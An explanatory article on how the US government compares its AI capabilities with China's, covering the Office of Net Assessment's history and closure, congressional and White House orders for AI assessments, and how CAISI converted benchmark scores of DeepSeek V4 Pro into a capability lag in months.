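# Government net assessments of US and foreign AI capabilities, and their effect on the AI race

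## What a net assessment is

Governments compare their artificial intelligence (AI) with that of rival countries to help them decide how much to spend, which exports to restrict, how fast to put AI into weapons and intelligence work, and whether an agreement with the other side would be safe. The United States' main rival is China. A government that believes it leads by two years may accept delays for safety testing that it would refuse if it believed it led by two months. It can overestimate or underestimate its lead, and its rival will plan around what it seems to believe.

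A net assessment is the most ambitious form of such a comparison. It weighs the strengths, weaknesses and trends of two or more rivals, and how each would respond to the others. "Net" has roughly the same meaning as in bookkeeping, the balance after one side is set against the other, though analysts rarely calculate it numerically. The practice developed in the Pentagon during the Cold War and was based for half a century in the Office of Net Assessment (ONA). Most of what ONA wrote is secret. The New York Times (2025) quoted Eliot Cohen, a political scientist and former State Department official, as recalling that some of its products "went to only one or two consumers". Outsiders know the method from charters, old memoranda and the recollections of people who worked there. Secrecy also makes AI assessments hard to study. A published comparison is much better evidence than a legal order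 to make one, and an inference about secret work is weaker than either.

Comparing AI capabilities also requires some technical terms. An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training on text and other data. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so models soon lose the label. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, so anyone can download and run it. Foreign testers can run an open-weight model on their own computers and examine it for as long as they like, but they can reach a private model only through the developer's service, if at all. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, used to compare models. Compute is the processing power used to train and run models, which in practice means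 specialised chips and the electricity to power them.

### Andrew Marshall's office

For most of its life, ONA was the work of one man, Andrew Marshall. He joined the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked mainly for the Air Force, in 1949, and in the early 1970s he served under Henry Kissinger at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president. His first attempt to get net assessments written there went badly. The NSC's *Program for National Net Assessment*, a memorandum apparently written by Marshall as James Schlesinger was taking over the CIA, complains of "the bureaucratic obstacles that have held us up thus far" and suggests that the NSC give up the work if nobody can organise it within a couple of months.

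Schlesinger soon moved to the Pentagon and took the idea with him. In *Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust*, Andrew Krepinevich traces ONA to a 1973 agreement between Kissinger and Schlesinger. The office was to give the Secretary of Defense independent assessments of the military competition with the Soviet Union, including its current state, its direction, and the areas where the United States had or lacked an advantage. Marshall directed the office from 16 November 1973 to 5 January 2015, according to the Office of the Secretary of War Historical Office's *Department of Defense Key Officials* (2026). His successor, James Baker, stayed until the office closed.

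The closest thing to an official definition of net assessment is in the director's charter, Directive 5111.11. The Department of Defense's *Director of Net Assessment* (2020) defines it as "the comparative analysis of military, technological, political, economic, and other factors" that determine countries' relative military strength. Its purpose is to find problems and opportunities that senior officials should know about. The definition covers technology and economics only as they bear on military power, so a comparison of chatbots or of AI companies' revenue doesn't qualify unless it is connected to what armed forces could do. The director could also send an assessment straight to the Secretary without any other official's approval, a freedom Congress had written into law. That independence matters because each armed service has a financial stake in how strong or weak it looks.

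### How the method works

Practitioners disagree about how far net assessment follows a set procedure. A literature review by the Knowledge Services Center at USAID, the US foreign aid agency, described it as "a core set of practices rather than a single type of activity". The order of work below is reconstructed from the charter, Marshall's papers and accounts by people who knew the office.

An analyst begins by choosing a competition and a question about it. Under the directive, the director could narrow the subject by theatre, region, domain, function or mission, and the assessment's usefulness depends heavily on that choice. "Who is ahead in AI?" has no answer an official could use, but an analyst who asks "Will AI help China find American submarines by 2035?" at least knows which facts to collect.

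The next step is to describe both sides in the same terms. The Lexington Institute's *Time For A New Military Net Assessment* describes a process that started with a thorough count of each side's forces. Analysts then added how those forces might fight in different kinds of conflict, and changes in alliances, technology and budgets. Even describing one's own side is hard, because it requires candour from services with something to lose and measures that can withstand a hostile reader. In a declassified Department of Defense memorandum (1974), a reviewer of a naval net assessment agreed with its message but found its measures and comparisons "still rather crude". He warned that anyone with "a moderate degree of sophistication" could partly discredit them.

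After completing both descriptions, the analyst looks for asymmetries, meaning differences in kind that a like-for-like comparison hides. In a war in Central Europe, a Soviet tank might have met an American tank, but it might equally have met a helicopter, a minefield or an anti-tank missile that cost a fraction of the tank's price. Comparing only the two sides' tanks would have left out these other weapons. Differences in geography, training, alliances and bureaucratic habits can also be asymmetries, and they are often what a rival can exploit.

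A net assessment next examines trends over years, and preferably decades. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *RMA Update* (1994) shows Marshall studying such trends. RMA stands for "revolution in military affairs", the hypothesis that warfare would change fundamentally over the following two or three decades. To test it, he was funding historical studies of the 1920s and 1930s, when armies and navies learned how to use tanks and aircraft. He concluded that such changes take about twenty years, and that the size and character of the improvement, much more than its speed, make them revolutionary. He also noted that some officers had a fairly clear picture of tank warfare and strategic bombing by the early 1920s, while nobody in 1994 had an equally clear picture of where things would end up. This difference counted against his hypothesis, or at least against anyone's ability to act on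 it. Marshall conceded that parts of the office's first assessment of the subject, from July 1992, had been weak, and that its analysis of likely competitors needed work.

A net assessment also considers how each side sees the balance, because deterrence depends on what the opponent believes, and opponents do not measure things the way Americans do. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes how Schlesinger came to this view. American estimators had expected Moscow to build large intercontinental forces, and this expectation fed the "missile gap" scare of the late 1950s. Soviet planners instead built few long-range weapons and favoured shorter-range ones. Schlesinger thought the German invasion of 1941 had fixed their attention on an attack from Western Europe. A purely technical estimate of what Soviet factories could produce would not have revealed this.

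Finally, the analyst diagnoses the problem but leaves others to recommend what to do about it. ONA's 1992 assessment, later published by CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, was unusual because it was speculative about the future and needed hardly any classified information, but it followed this practice. It presented issues to Pentagon leaders as questions: how to recognise promising innovations, how to protect the careers of the officers behind them, and what role allies would play. The reason for this restraint is practical, since an office that recommends particular weapons becomes one more lobby and its readers start to discount its facts. The separation was less strict in practice, because the 2020 directive also had the director represent the Secretary when the NSC turned national net assessments into competitive strategies.

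### Estimates, counts, games and scores

Several other products look like net assessments, and people often use the names loosely. An intelligence estimate is a judgement by intelligence agencies about a foreign country, normally without a matching analysis of their own side. For example, the agencies might conclude that China will field a certain number of autonomous drones by a certain year, but they mostly don't assess whether American forces could cope with them. The directive made ONA's director the Pentagon's main point of contact for joint net assessments with the intelligence agencies, presumably because neither ONA nor the agencies had the necessary information about both sides.

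A force count gives only quantities. In a war game, people play both sides of a conflict, which can reveal a move that nobody had thought of. But each game follows one path from one set of assumptions. The directive lists games as one of the director's twelve duties, to help judge how American capabilities would perform against an adversary's.

Benchmarks cover both sides, but they compare only models, so a table of scores is not a net assessment of AI. Two models with the same score may differ greatly in how much they cost to run, how many copies each country has the compute to operate, and whether either army uses them. A score also can't show what one government will do when it learns the other's score. National rankings cover whole countries, but they combine research papers, investment, talent and other factors into a single number, using weights the compiler chose. The calculation includes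 no opponent, so a country can drop two places even if nothing has changed between it and its rival.

### The Soviet defence burden

The clearest example of what a two-sided analysis adds is a dispute over how much of its national output the Soviet Union spent on its military. In the early 1970s the CIA put the figure at about 6 to 8 percent, not very far from the American share. Its analysts reached this figure largely by estimating how many tanks, missiles and soldiers the Soviet Union had, putting a price on each, and dividing the total by their estimate of the Soviet economy.

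Marshall thought the result implausibly low, and he and Schlesinger pressed the CIA on it. In 1976 the agency roughly doubled its figure, to 11 to 13 percent. Its count of Soviet forces had hardly changed, but new evidence indicated that Soviet arms factories were far less efficient than it had assumed, so the same weapons had taken much more of the country's resources to make.

Marshall believed that even the new figure was too low, because he thought the CIA had overestimated national output and left out some military spending. The burden is military cost divided by national output, so correcting either error raises it. As an invented example, suppose the CIA puts the cost at 120 units and output at 1,000, which gives a burden of 12 percent. If true output is 750, the burden rises to 16 percent. If the CIA has also left out 30 units of spending on things like civil defence, support for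 client states and factory space held idle for wartime, the cost becomes 150 and the burden 20 percent. Marshall made both kinds of correction, and by the 1980s he put the real share well above the CIA's estimate.

The cost of Soviet forces mattered a great deal to someone planning a twenty-year competition, though not to a general counting tanks, since a tank's price doesn't change how dangerous it is. A Soviet Union spending 20 percent of its output on defence was straining to keep up with an America spending about 6 percent, so planners could ask which American moves would strain it further. Answering that drew on the study of Soviet habits. The National Institute for Public Policy recounts that Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus, who had worked together on Soviet military spending, saw a Soviet bureaucracy scarred by the German invasion. In the same spirit, ONA argued that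 American bombers were worth having partly because Moscow would spend so heavily on air defences against them. That argument depends on knowing the other side's costs, fears and likely reply, which a count of bombers doesn't provide.

The episode was only a partial success. Planners rather than markets set Soviet prices, so a "true" burden may not exist, and economists still disagree about the figure. People also interpreted the CIA's revision in opposite ways. Marshall saw it as a sign of strain, while others in Washington drew the more alarming conclusion that Soviet leaders wanted military power so badly that they would starve their own people to get it. A better estimate does not prevent threat inflation, the presentation of a rival as stronger or more dangerous than the evidence supports.

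### Closure and partial return

On 13 March 2025 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, ordered ONA abolished. His memorandum, obtained by Breaking Defense, moved the civilian staff to other "mission critical positions", sent the military staff back to their services and cancelled the office's contracts (*Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment*, 2025). *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (Bertuca, 2025) reports that the stated plan was to "rebuild it" in line with the department's strategic priorities.

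The critics complained of waste. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, had pursued the office for years over its research contracts, especially those with Stefan Halper, an academic who had also been an FBI informant in the bureau's inquiry into the 2016 Trump campaign. The Pentagon's inspector general had found the paperwork on those contracts inadequate. *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan* (Lubin, 2025) reported a claim that closing ONA would save more than $20 million a year. The Halper connection also gave the decision a political side. The day after the order, a Pentagon account on X accused ONA of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax". *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore institute, concluded that politics had at least partly driven the closure.

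Krepinevich, who once worked at ONA, called for its closure to be urgently reversed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that also published his essay, reported that the office had about a dozen people and a research budget of roughly $20 million, and credited it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades in advance. Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon strategist, questioned the wisdom of closing an office devoted to long-term competition with major powers, according to the Times report as excerpted in Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*. The same report put ONA's cost at $10 million to $20 million a year, compared with a Pentagon budget of about $850 billion.

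ONA's defenders have the stronger argument on cost, since the whole office took less than three thousandths of one percent of the budget. The quality of its work is much harder to judge from outside, because secrecy hides failures as well as successes, and the people best placed to vouch for ONA mostly worked for it. The New York Times noted that its high-risk research sometimes produced no tangible or immediate results, which is consistent with either long-range work or waste. The RSIS warning that closing the office would raise the risk of miscalculation with China is plausible, but it was a forecast made within three weeks of the order.

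Hegseth restored the office in October 2025, with a lower standing and a smaller budget. In June 2026, however, the Pentagon's Historical Office still listed the director's post among "Former and Disestablished Positions", abolished on 13 March 2025, with no successor to Baker. This may be because the revived office no longer has a director who reports directly to the Secretary, but that is an inference.

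The public budget figures cover only a small part of the office's spending. HigherGov's *ODNA Technology and Resource Analysis*, a compilation of official data, lists $2.9 million for ONA's research line in 2025 and a request for $3.5 million for 2026. The Pentagon published that request at the end of June 2025, when the office did not officially exist. The line has not reached $5 million since 2014, so most of the office's old $10 million to $20 million in funding must have come from other accounts, and the line cannot show how deep the cut went. The planned work under it includes possible revolutionary advances in the biosciences and some analysis in "information-related areas", but does not mention AI by name. ONA may well have written a secret net assessment of American and Chinese AI, but the public orders to compare the two have gone mainly to other parts of the government.

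## Which US agencies must compare AI capabilities

The White House has divided the job of comparing American and foreign AI among the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department, and Congress has added its own orders. These orders aren't equally binding. A statute binds an agency until it expires or Congress repeals it. A White House plan sets out what the president wants agencies to do, and he can drop it at any time. A bill that hasn't passed shows only which comparisons some members of Congress want.

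### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on 23 July 2025. *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the plan to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and acting national security adviser.

One recommendation in the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in ETO AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies, uses the term "net assessment". Under it, the Pentagon should work with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies, to "regularly update" joint assessments of how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries' "national security establishments" have adopted AI tools. The Pentagon and the agencies should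 then keep adjusting their own use of AI "based on these AI net assessments". ONA was closed when the plan came out.

The recommendation is to compare how widely each side uses AI, so having better models would not settle the comparison. More staff officers could be using a Chinese model even if it were well behind the best American one. America's AI Action Plan treats adoption as a US weakness, and blames slow adoption in large organisations, more than any shortage of good models, for holding AI back. The comparison would cover both sides, which most government work on Chinese AI does not. It would still fall short of a net assessment as Marshall's office understood the term, because the recommendation does not call for analysis of how a rival would respond. The comparison's only stated purpose is to guide American adoption.

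The Pentagon would also be leading a study of itself, a conflict of interest that ONA's independence was meant to prevent. Officials who run AI programmes might overstate their progress to please the White House, or overstate China's to win a larger budget.

The plan also recommends that the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and CAISI collect and share intelligence on "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Another recommendation is for the Commerce Department to work with intelligence officials to find out where export-controlled chips end up. Anyone estimating China's compute would need that information too.

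CAISI has the most explicit mandate to assess both American and foreign AI. The Commerce Department created it in June 2025 by renaming the Biden-era AI Safety Institute and giving it new priorities. Its founding instructions included assessing the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international AI competition. The Action Plan repeated that list seven weeks later as part of a wider security task, which includes looking for backdoors (hidden means of access) and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. CAISI is also supposed to check Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results "as appropriate". It has published evaluations of Chinese models since the autumn of 2025.

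CAISI depends on private companies for the American half of a comparison, whereas Marshall's analysts could ask the Navy about its submarines. However unhelpful the Navy was, it worked for the same Secretary as they did. Under the plan, CAISI evaluates the companies' frontier models "in partnership" with them, looking for risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The plan says that because America leads, the dangers in American models are "likely to be a preview" of what adversaries will soon have. This assumes the result that a comparison is supposed to establish. If a Chinese laboratory moved ahead in some field, tests of American models would give no warning of it.

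To see how the plan's assignments might fit together, suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. CAISI can download it and test it on the same tasks as the best American models. The intelligence agencies would try to learn what the download can't show, such as whether the company has a stronger unreleased model and which Chinese military units use either one. The Energy Department, whose laboratories run some of the country's largest computers, could help judge how much compute the project needed. Pentagon staff would then report how many US military units have similar tools and how they use them. National Security Council officials would be among the likely readers of the resulting comparison.

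CAISI could publish its test scores, but the agencies would classify nearly everything about unreleased models and Chinese units because the details might reveal how they got the information. Outsiders would therefore learn how two models performed but little or nothing about who was using them.

All of this comes from what the plan calls "recommended policy actions". CSET stresses that the plan's key items are proposals. The ones on comparing countries have no deadlines and no requirement to report to Congress. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* found that a majority of the plan's 103 recommendations had seen progress, but that total doesn't show whether the adoption assessments were among them.

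### What Congress has enacted

Most of Congress's orders are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy but does not provide money. It has passed every year since 1961, as Smith notes in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026), so members try to attach whatever they want enacted. Each act is named for a fiscal year that begins in October, and the FY2026 act became law in December 2025.

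The most direct requirement was section 1251 of the FY2022 act, which ordered comparisons of American and Chinese efforts in a list of military technologies. But the act dates from December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, so any AI comparison made in the act's early years would be badly out of date.

Two years later Congress gave the intelligence agencies a narrower task. Section 6503 of the FY2023 intelligence act had already required the Director of National Intelligence to set up a working group to assess China's economic and technological capabilities. The new provision, in ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7511*, adds a detailed assessment of Chinese investment in AI, biotechnology and new energy technologies. The working group must also identify China's competitive practices in these fields, ways to counter them, and weaknesses in America's own supply chains. Only the last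 item concerns the United States, and it is limited to vulnerabilities such as dependence on Chinese parts, so it would not show, for example, where China depends on American parts.

Section 7511 also required the Director to brief the congressional intelligence committees within 45 days on the "expected timeline" for setting up the working group and on any resources or legal powers the group lacked. Congress had ordered the group a year earlier, but that order had evidently not produced an assessment. Either the group did not yet exist or the committees did not know whether it did.

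Section 1535 of the FY2026 act creates an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee in the Pentagon to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide range of work. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, and most of the other members are senior deputies from the armed services and officials responsible for research or AI. The committee's report to Congress is due on 31 January 2027.

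The committee must assess the possible paths of adversaries' AI technology, military operations and doctrine, including any pursuit of AGI. It must also analyse threats from the use of advanced AI and offer options for countering them. The law does not name China, though Basumallik and colleagues think it is probably the main concern. On the American side, the committee must forecast where advanced models are heading, analyse what would happen if the Pentagon built them into its networks, and write a strategy for adopting and controlling them. A report covering all this would contain much of the information needed for a net assessment. But none of the duties, as Basumallik and colleagues describe them, requires the committee to compare the two sides, so it could meet its obligations by assessing each separately.

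The committee may also be too weak to do more. Congress gave it no staff or budget and required it to meet only once every three months, which could mean three or four meetings before the report is due. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its busy members may hand the work to subordinates whose main aim is to satisfy Congress. The law required the Pentagon to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. As of 30 June, no public document showed whether it had done so, though the law doesn't require an announcement. Senator Jim Banks wrote to Hegseth in March to ask for a staff briefing within 60 days, and suggested topics related to US-China competition.

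The same act requires a separate review of the Pentagon's own AI, on a slower schedule. Section 1533 requires a team of technology officials to design a standard method for assessing the models that the department uses. The team must finish the method by June 2027 and assess the major systems by 1 January 2028. The Steering Committee must report on adversaries eleven months before that second deadline, and it will cease to exist on 31 December 2027, the day before the deadline.

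The review also leaves out systems with fewer than 500 users a year and those used only for research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. An analyst who relied on the review for US capabilities might therefore compare China's best experimental work with the Pentagon's everyday office tools.

### Bills and amendments

Several members of Congress have tried to require a fuller comparison. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, proposed adding a Pentagon initiative on advanced AI to the FY2026 act. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Moolenaar, 2025) would have required the department to compare its adoption of AI with other nations' and measure China's progress against that of "United States entities". It also covered how each country's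 leading researchers and policymakers think about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

Legislation rarely covers this last subject, which matters for any judgement about racing. A Chinese leadership that feared losing control of its AI systems would behave differently from one that saw only an opportunity, even if both had the same chips. Moolenaar also wanted the Pentagon to visit AI companies and interview their researchers, which would have helped with the American side of the comparison. More aggressive parts of the proposal included identifying the best ways to disrupt Chinese AI projects. The initiative is not among the provisions of the enacted law that Basumallik and colleagues discuss.

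H.R. 6275, a House bill, would give the work to the Secretary of Commerce. According to Congress Docket's *Report on artificial intelligence power of china*, the Secretary would report on China's advanced AI within 180 days of enactment and then every year for three years. In June 2026 James Moylan, Guam's delegate to the House, offered a section with the same title, timetable and recipients as an amendment to the FY2027 defence bill, so H.R. 6275 had presumably not become law by then.

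*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Moylan, 2026) mostly lists what the Secretary would have to report. The list includes the processing power, memory, manufacturing cost and number produced of Chinese AI chips, along with the factories that make them, the machines in those factories and the software used to design the chips. It also includes the computing capacity of the five best-equipped Chinese organisations, public subsidies and the price of humanoid robots. For each important Chinese model, the report would give its size, training compute and benchmark scores, and describe how the Chinese military, government and businesses use it.

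The clearest comparison is in the part on models, where the Secretary would assess Chinese models against the most advanced American ones on their ability to carry out cyberattacks, their knowledge of biology and viruses, and how far they could automate AI research. Elsewhere the text requires a few comparisons with foreign chipmakers and software firms, but no equivalent account of American chips, subsidies or military use. The resulting report would be a very good force count. An analyst would need that count to write a net assessment, but would still have to do most of the American half.

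The report would go to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, which oversee export controls. This explains the interest in where each Chinese factory bought its equipment. The Commerce Department would be in an awkward position, because it administers those controls and would supply much of the evidence on whether they work.

Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed giving a similar task to the Pentagon. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer set up a permanent cell to monitor progress towards AGI and military AI in China and other adversary countries. The cell would draw on secret reporting from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. At least once a year it would write a classified assessment covering autonomous weapons, command systems,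 cyber operations and other uses. It would also keep a secret database of Chinese programmes, recording who runs them, what supplies they depend on and when they might succeed.

On its own, the cell would produce intelligence estimates, because it would study only adversaries. The rest of Harrigan's amendment comes closer to net assessment, because the same official would also have to run war games about advanced AI, look for gaps in the Pentagon's own preparations and analyse "strategic competition" with China. The cell itself would have to propose ways to keep the United States in the lead and to "avoid or mitigate" threats arising from the competition. Few other official texts call for the people who measure the competition to consider its dangers. The choice of office is weaker, because the Chief Digital and AI Officer also promotes AI within the Pentagon and could use an alarming report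 about China to support a budget request.

None of these proposals for the FY2027 act had become law by 8 December 2026, because the act had not been enacted. House Republicans (2026) announced in July that the House had passed its version. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a new text on 8 December, with differences still to settle. Smith reports that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with a lot of other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

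The House Rules Committee's *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) seems to omit Harrigan's cell from subtitle B of title II, where he had proposed adding it. No section in that subtitle has a title resembling his. But the bill is 4,110 pages long and has a separate division on intelligence, so a version of his idea, or of Moylan's, could be elsewhere in it.

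The House did adopt two amendments that address adversaries' AI and US AI separately, but neither requires a comparison. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists both. One, from Vern Buchanan of Florida, calls for a Pentagon report on AI-powered threats to the military, including adversaries' use of AI for surveillance and targeting. The other, from Kat Cammack, also of Florida, requires a strategy for spreading AI through the department and the defence industry. The House approved both by voice vote in the same package.

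### What the public can read

The intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment is the best-known public statement on foreign AI, and it covers only foreign threats. In the March 2025 edition, the agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This is a judgement about China's intentions. To say whether the strategy was likely to succeed, the agencies would also have had to assess American companies, chips and policy.

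The Pentagon's annual report on Chinese military power, which Congress has required since the FY2000 defence act, likewise describes China's forces, doctrine and technology without a matching account of America's. In March 2026, With Honor, an organisation that supports military veterans in Congress, proposed adding to it an assessment of progress towards AGI (*FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate*, 2026). This would widen the report's coverage of AI, but the report would probably still cover only one side.

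The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission comes closer to studying both, because Congress created it in 2000 to examine how the two countries' economic relationship affects American security. Congressional leaders appoint its members, who hold public hearings, publish an annual report and recommend legislation. The commission can describe American weaknesses more freely than the Pentagon can, but much of its evidence comes from witnesses and published research. CAISI's staff, by contrast, can run the same tests on Chinese and American models, but its published results include little about armies or economies.

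### What is known about secret assessments

No agency is publicly known to have finished a classified net assessment of American and Chinese AI. The Action Plan refers to "updating" joint assessments of adoption, which suggests some were already under way by July 2025, though officials also use that word loosely. Harrigan's amendment says his cell would need access to classified reporting on adversaries' AI programmes. The agencies very likely produce such reporting already, given how often Congress and the White House have asked about China.

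That is evidence for the Chinese half of the comparison. The American half is much more doubtful, because it requires candid information from private developers and from a Pentagon that has until 2028 to finish assessing its own major systems. It is also unclear who would combine the two halves, now that ONA has lost much of its standing. Members of Congress with access to secret material have kept proposing new offices and reports on the subject, which suggests that they were not satisfied with what they had. A comparison may still have existed, since they may not have seen everything, and some may have wanted a public version or credit for a law.

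The Steering Committee's report, due on 31 January 2027, is the only comparison-related report with a firm deadline. Congress may not publish it, even if it arrives on time.

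## How test scores become a lag in months

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model V4 Pro in late April 2026. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that put it about eight months behind the American frontier. This figure is a capability lag, the time between a leading country's model reaching a level of capability and a rival's model matching it. No test measures the lag directly, so CAISI converted the percentage of tasks each model solved into points on a common scale, then converted the points into months. Each stage involved choices, some of which could have changed the result by several months.

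### Running the tests

CAISI ran V4 on cloud-based Nvidia chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including the longest "thinking" mode. A badly configured model can score below its real ability, so CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests and got the same result. According to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, outside companies hosting open models sometimes serve slightly degraded versions. Testers who rely on those companies may overestimate the gap. CAISI avoided this problem by hosting V4 itself.

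Some of the benchmarks are exam questions with one answer. In others the model acts as an agent, working through many steps by running commands and reading the results. For these CAISI gave every model the same simple agent program, from the Inspect software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the same budget. It measured the budget in weighted tokens (a token is a short piece of text). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) counts text the model writes at 100 percent, each distinct piece of text it reads at 23 percent, and everything it reads, including repeats, at a further 2 percent. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and read the same million tokens ten times would use 730,000 weighted tokens. The limit was 1 million for two of the agent benchmarks and 500,000 for the third.

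The suite had nine benchmarks in five domains. CAISI compared V4 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (the strongest American model in the comparison), Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.4 mini (a smaller, cheaper OpenAI model).

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
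| Software | SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real bugs) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (puzzles) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
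| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All five | Points on CAISI's scale | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out tests, meaning their tasks are not public. V4's cyber score is partly an estimate because CAISI ran only some of the 285 challenges and used its statistical model to fill in the rest.

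### Putting the scores on one scale

Averaging these percentages would be a poor way to measure progress over several years, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and newer models tend to take newer tests. CAISI's chart covers 35 models and 16 benchmarks, not all of which V4 took. To compare the models, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. It uses right and wrong answers to estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Here the models are the test takers and the benchmark tasks are the questions.

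CAISI chose the simplest version, which gives each task a single number, its difficulty. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it, and the chance rises towards certainty as ability pulls ahead. A computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties until the formula fits the observed passes and failures as closely as possible. Only the differences matter, so V4's score of 800 means nothing until one compares it with another model's.

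The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because a given lead in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI measures ability in points, which it calls Elo after the chess rating system, and a 400-point lead multiplies the odds by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14 (10 to the power of 460/400). On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93 percent. On a harder task that V4 solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 percent of the time.

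These figures look too large beside the table because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. A very large lead on individual tasks can look more modest in the total score. V4 solved 46 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. If every puzzle were equally hard, 14 times the odds would put GPT-5.5 at about 93 percent, but it solved 79 percent. Suppose instead that V4 has a 90 percent chance on half of the tasks and a 10 percent chance on the rest, for an average of 50. With 14 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would solve 99 percent of the easy half and 61 percent of the hard half, for an average of 80.

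The one-parameter formula also matters for the dispute over V4 because, when two models attempt the same tasks, it gives the higher ability to the one with the higher total score, regardless of which tasks it solved. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Averaging the table this way gives GPT-5.5 about 83 percent and V4 about 63 percent. The hacking challenges account for 7.8 points of the 20-point difference, ARC-AGI-2 for 6.6, PortBench for 3.4, and the other six benchmarks together for 2.2.

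This breakdown is a rough calculation from the published scores, not CAISI's own, but it supports the main complaint in a survey of new open models. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) argues that three benchmarks explain the huge gap in points. Those three account for almost nine-tenths of the difference in average scores, and V4's result on the most influential of them is partly an estimate. Filling in missing answers is a normal use of item response theory, and the estimate may be accurate, but it is an awkward basis for the largest single part of the gap.

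The weights also make some tasks count far more than others. ARC-AGI-2 is the only benchmark in its domain, and its semi-private set has 120 puzzles. SWE-Bench Verified has 489 problems and shares the software domain with PortBench. Because each domain has equal weight, one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle counts about eight times as much as one SWE-Bench Verified problem. No theory of intelligence justifies that ratio. Equal weighting is a convention, but CAISI can't easily tune it to reach a particular result.

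The statistical method is less settled than the error margins suggest. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard tools were built for human exams. AI evaluations have fewer test takers and far more questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or bunched together. The one-parameter version also assumes that every task is equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. It is also unclear how the method handles PortBench, which awards partial credit, because the formula as CAISI describes it allows only right and wrong answers. CAISI has promised a fuller account of its method.

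### Turning points into months

To calculate a lag, CAISI plots each model's points against its release date. For each country, it keeps only the models that beat every earlier model from that country and fits a straight line to them. V4's lag is the time between its release and the date when the American line reached V4's score, measured horizontally on the chart. CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

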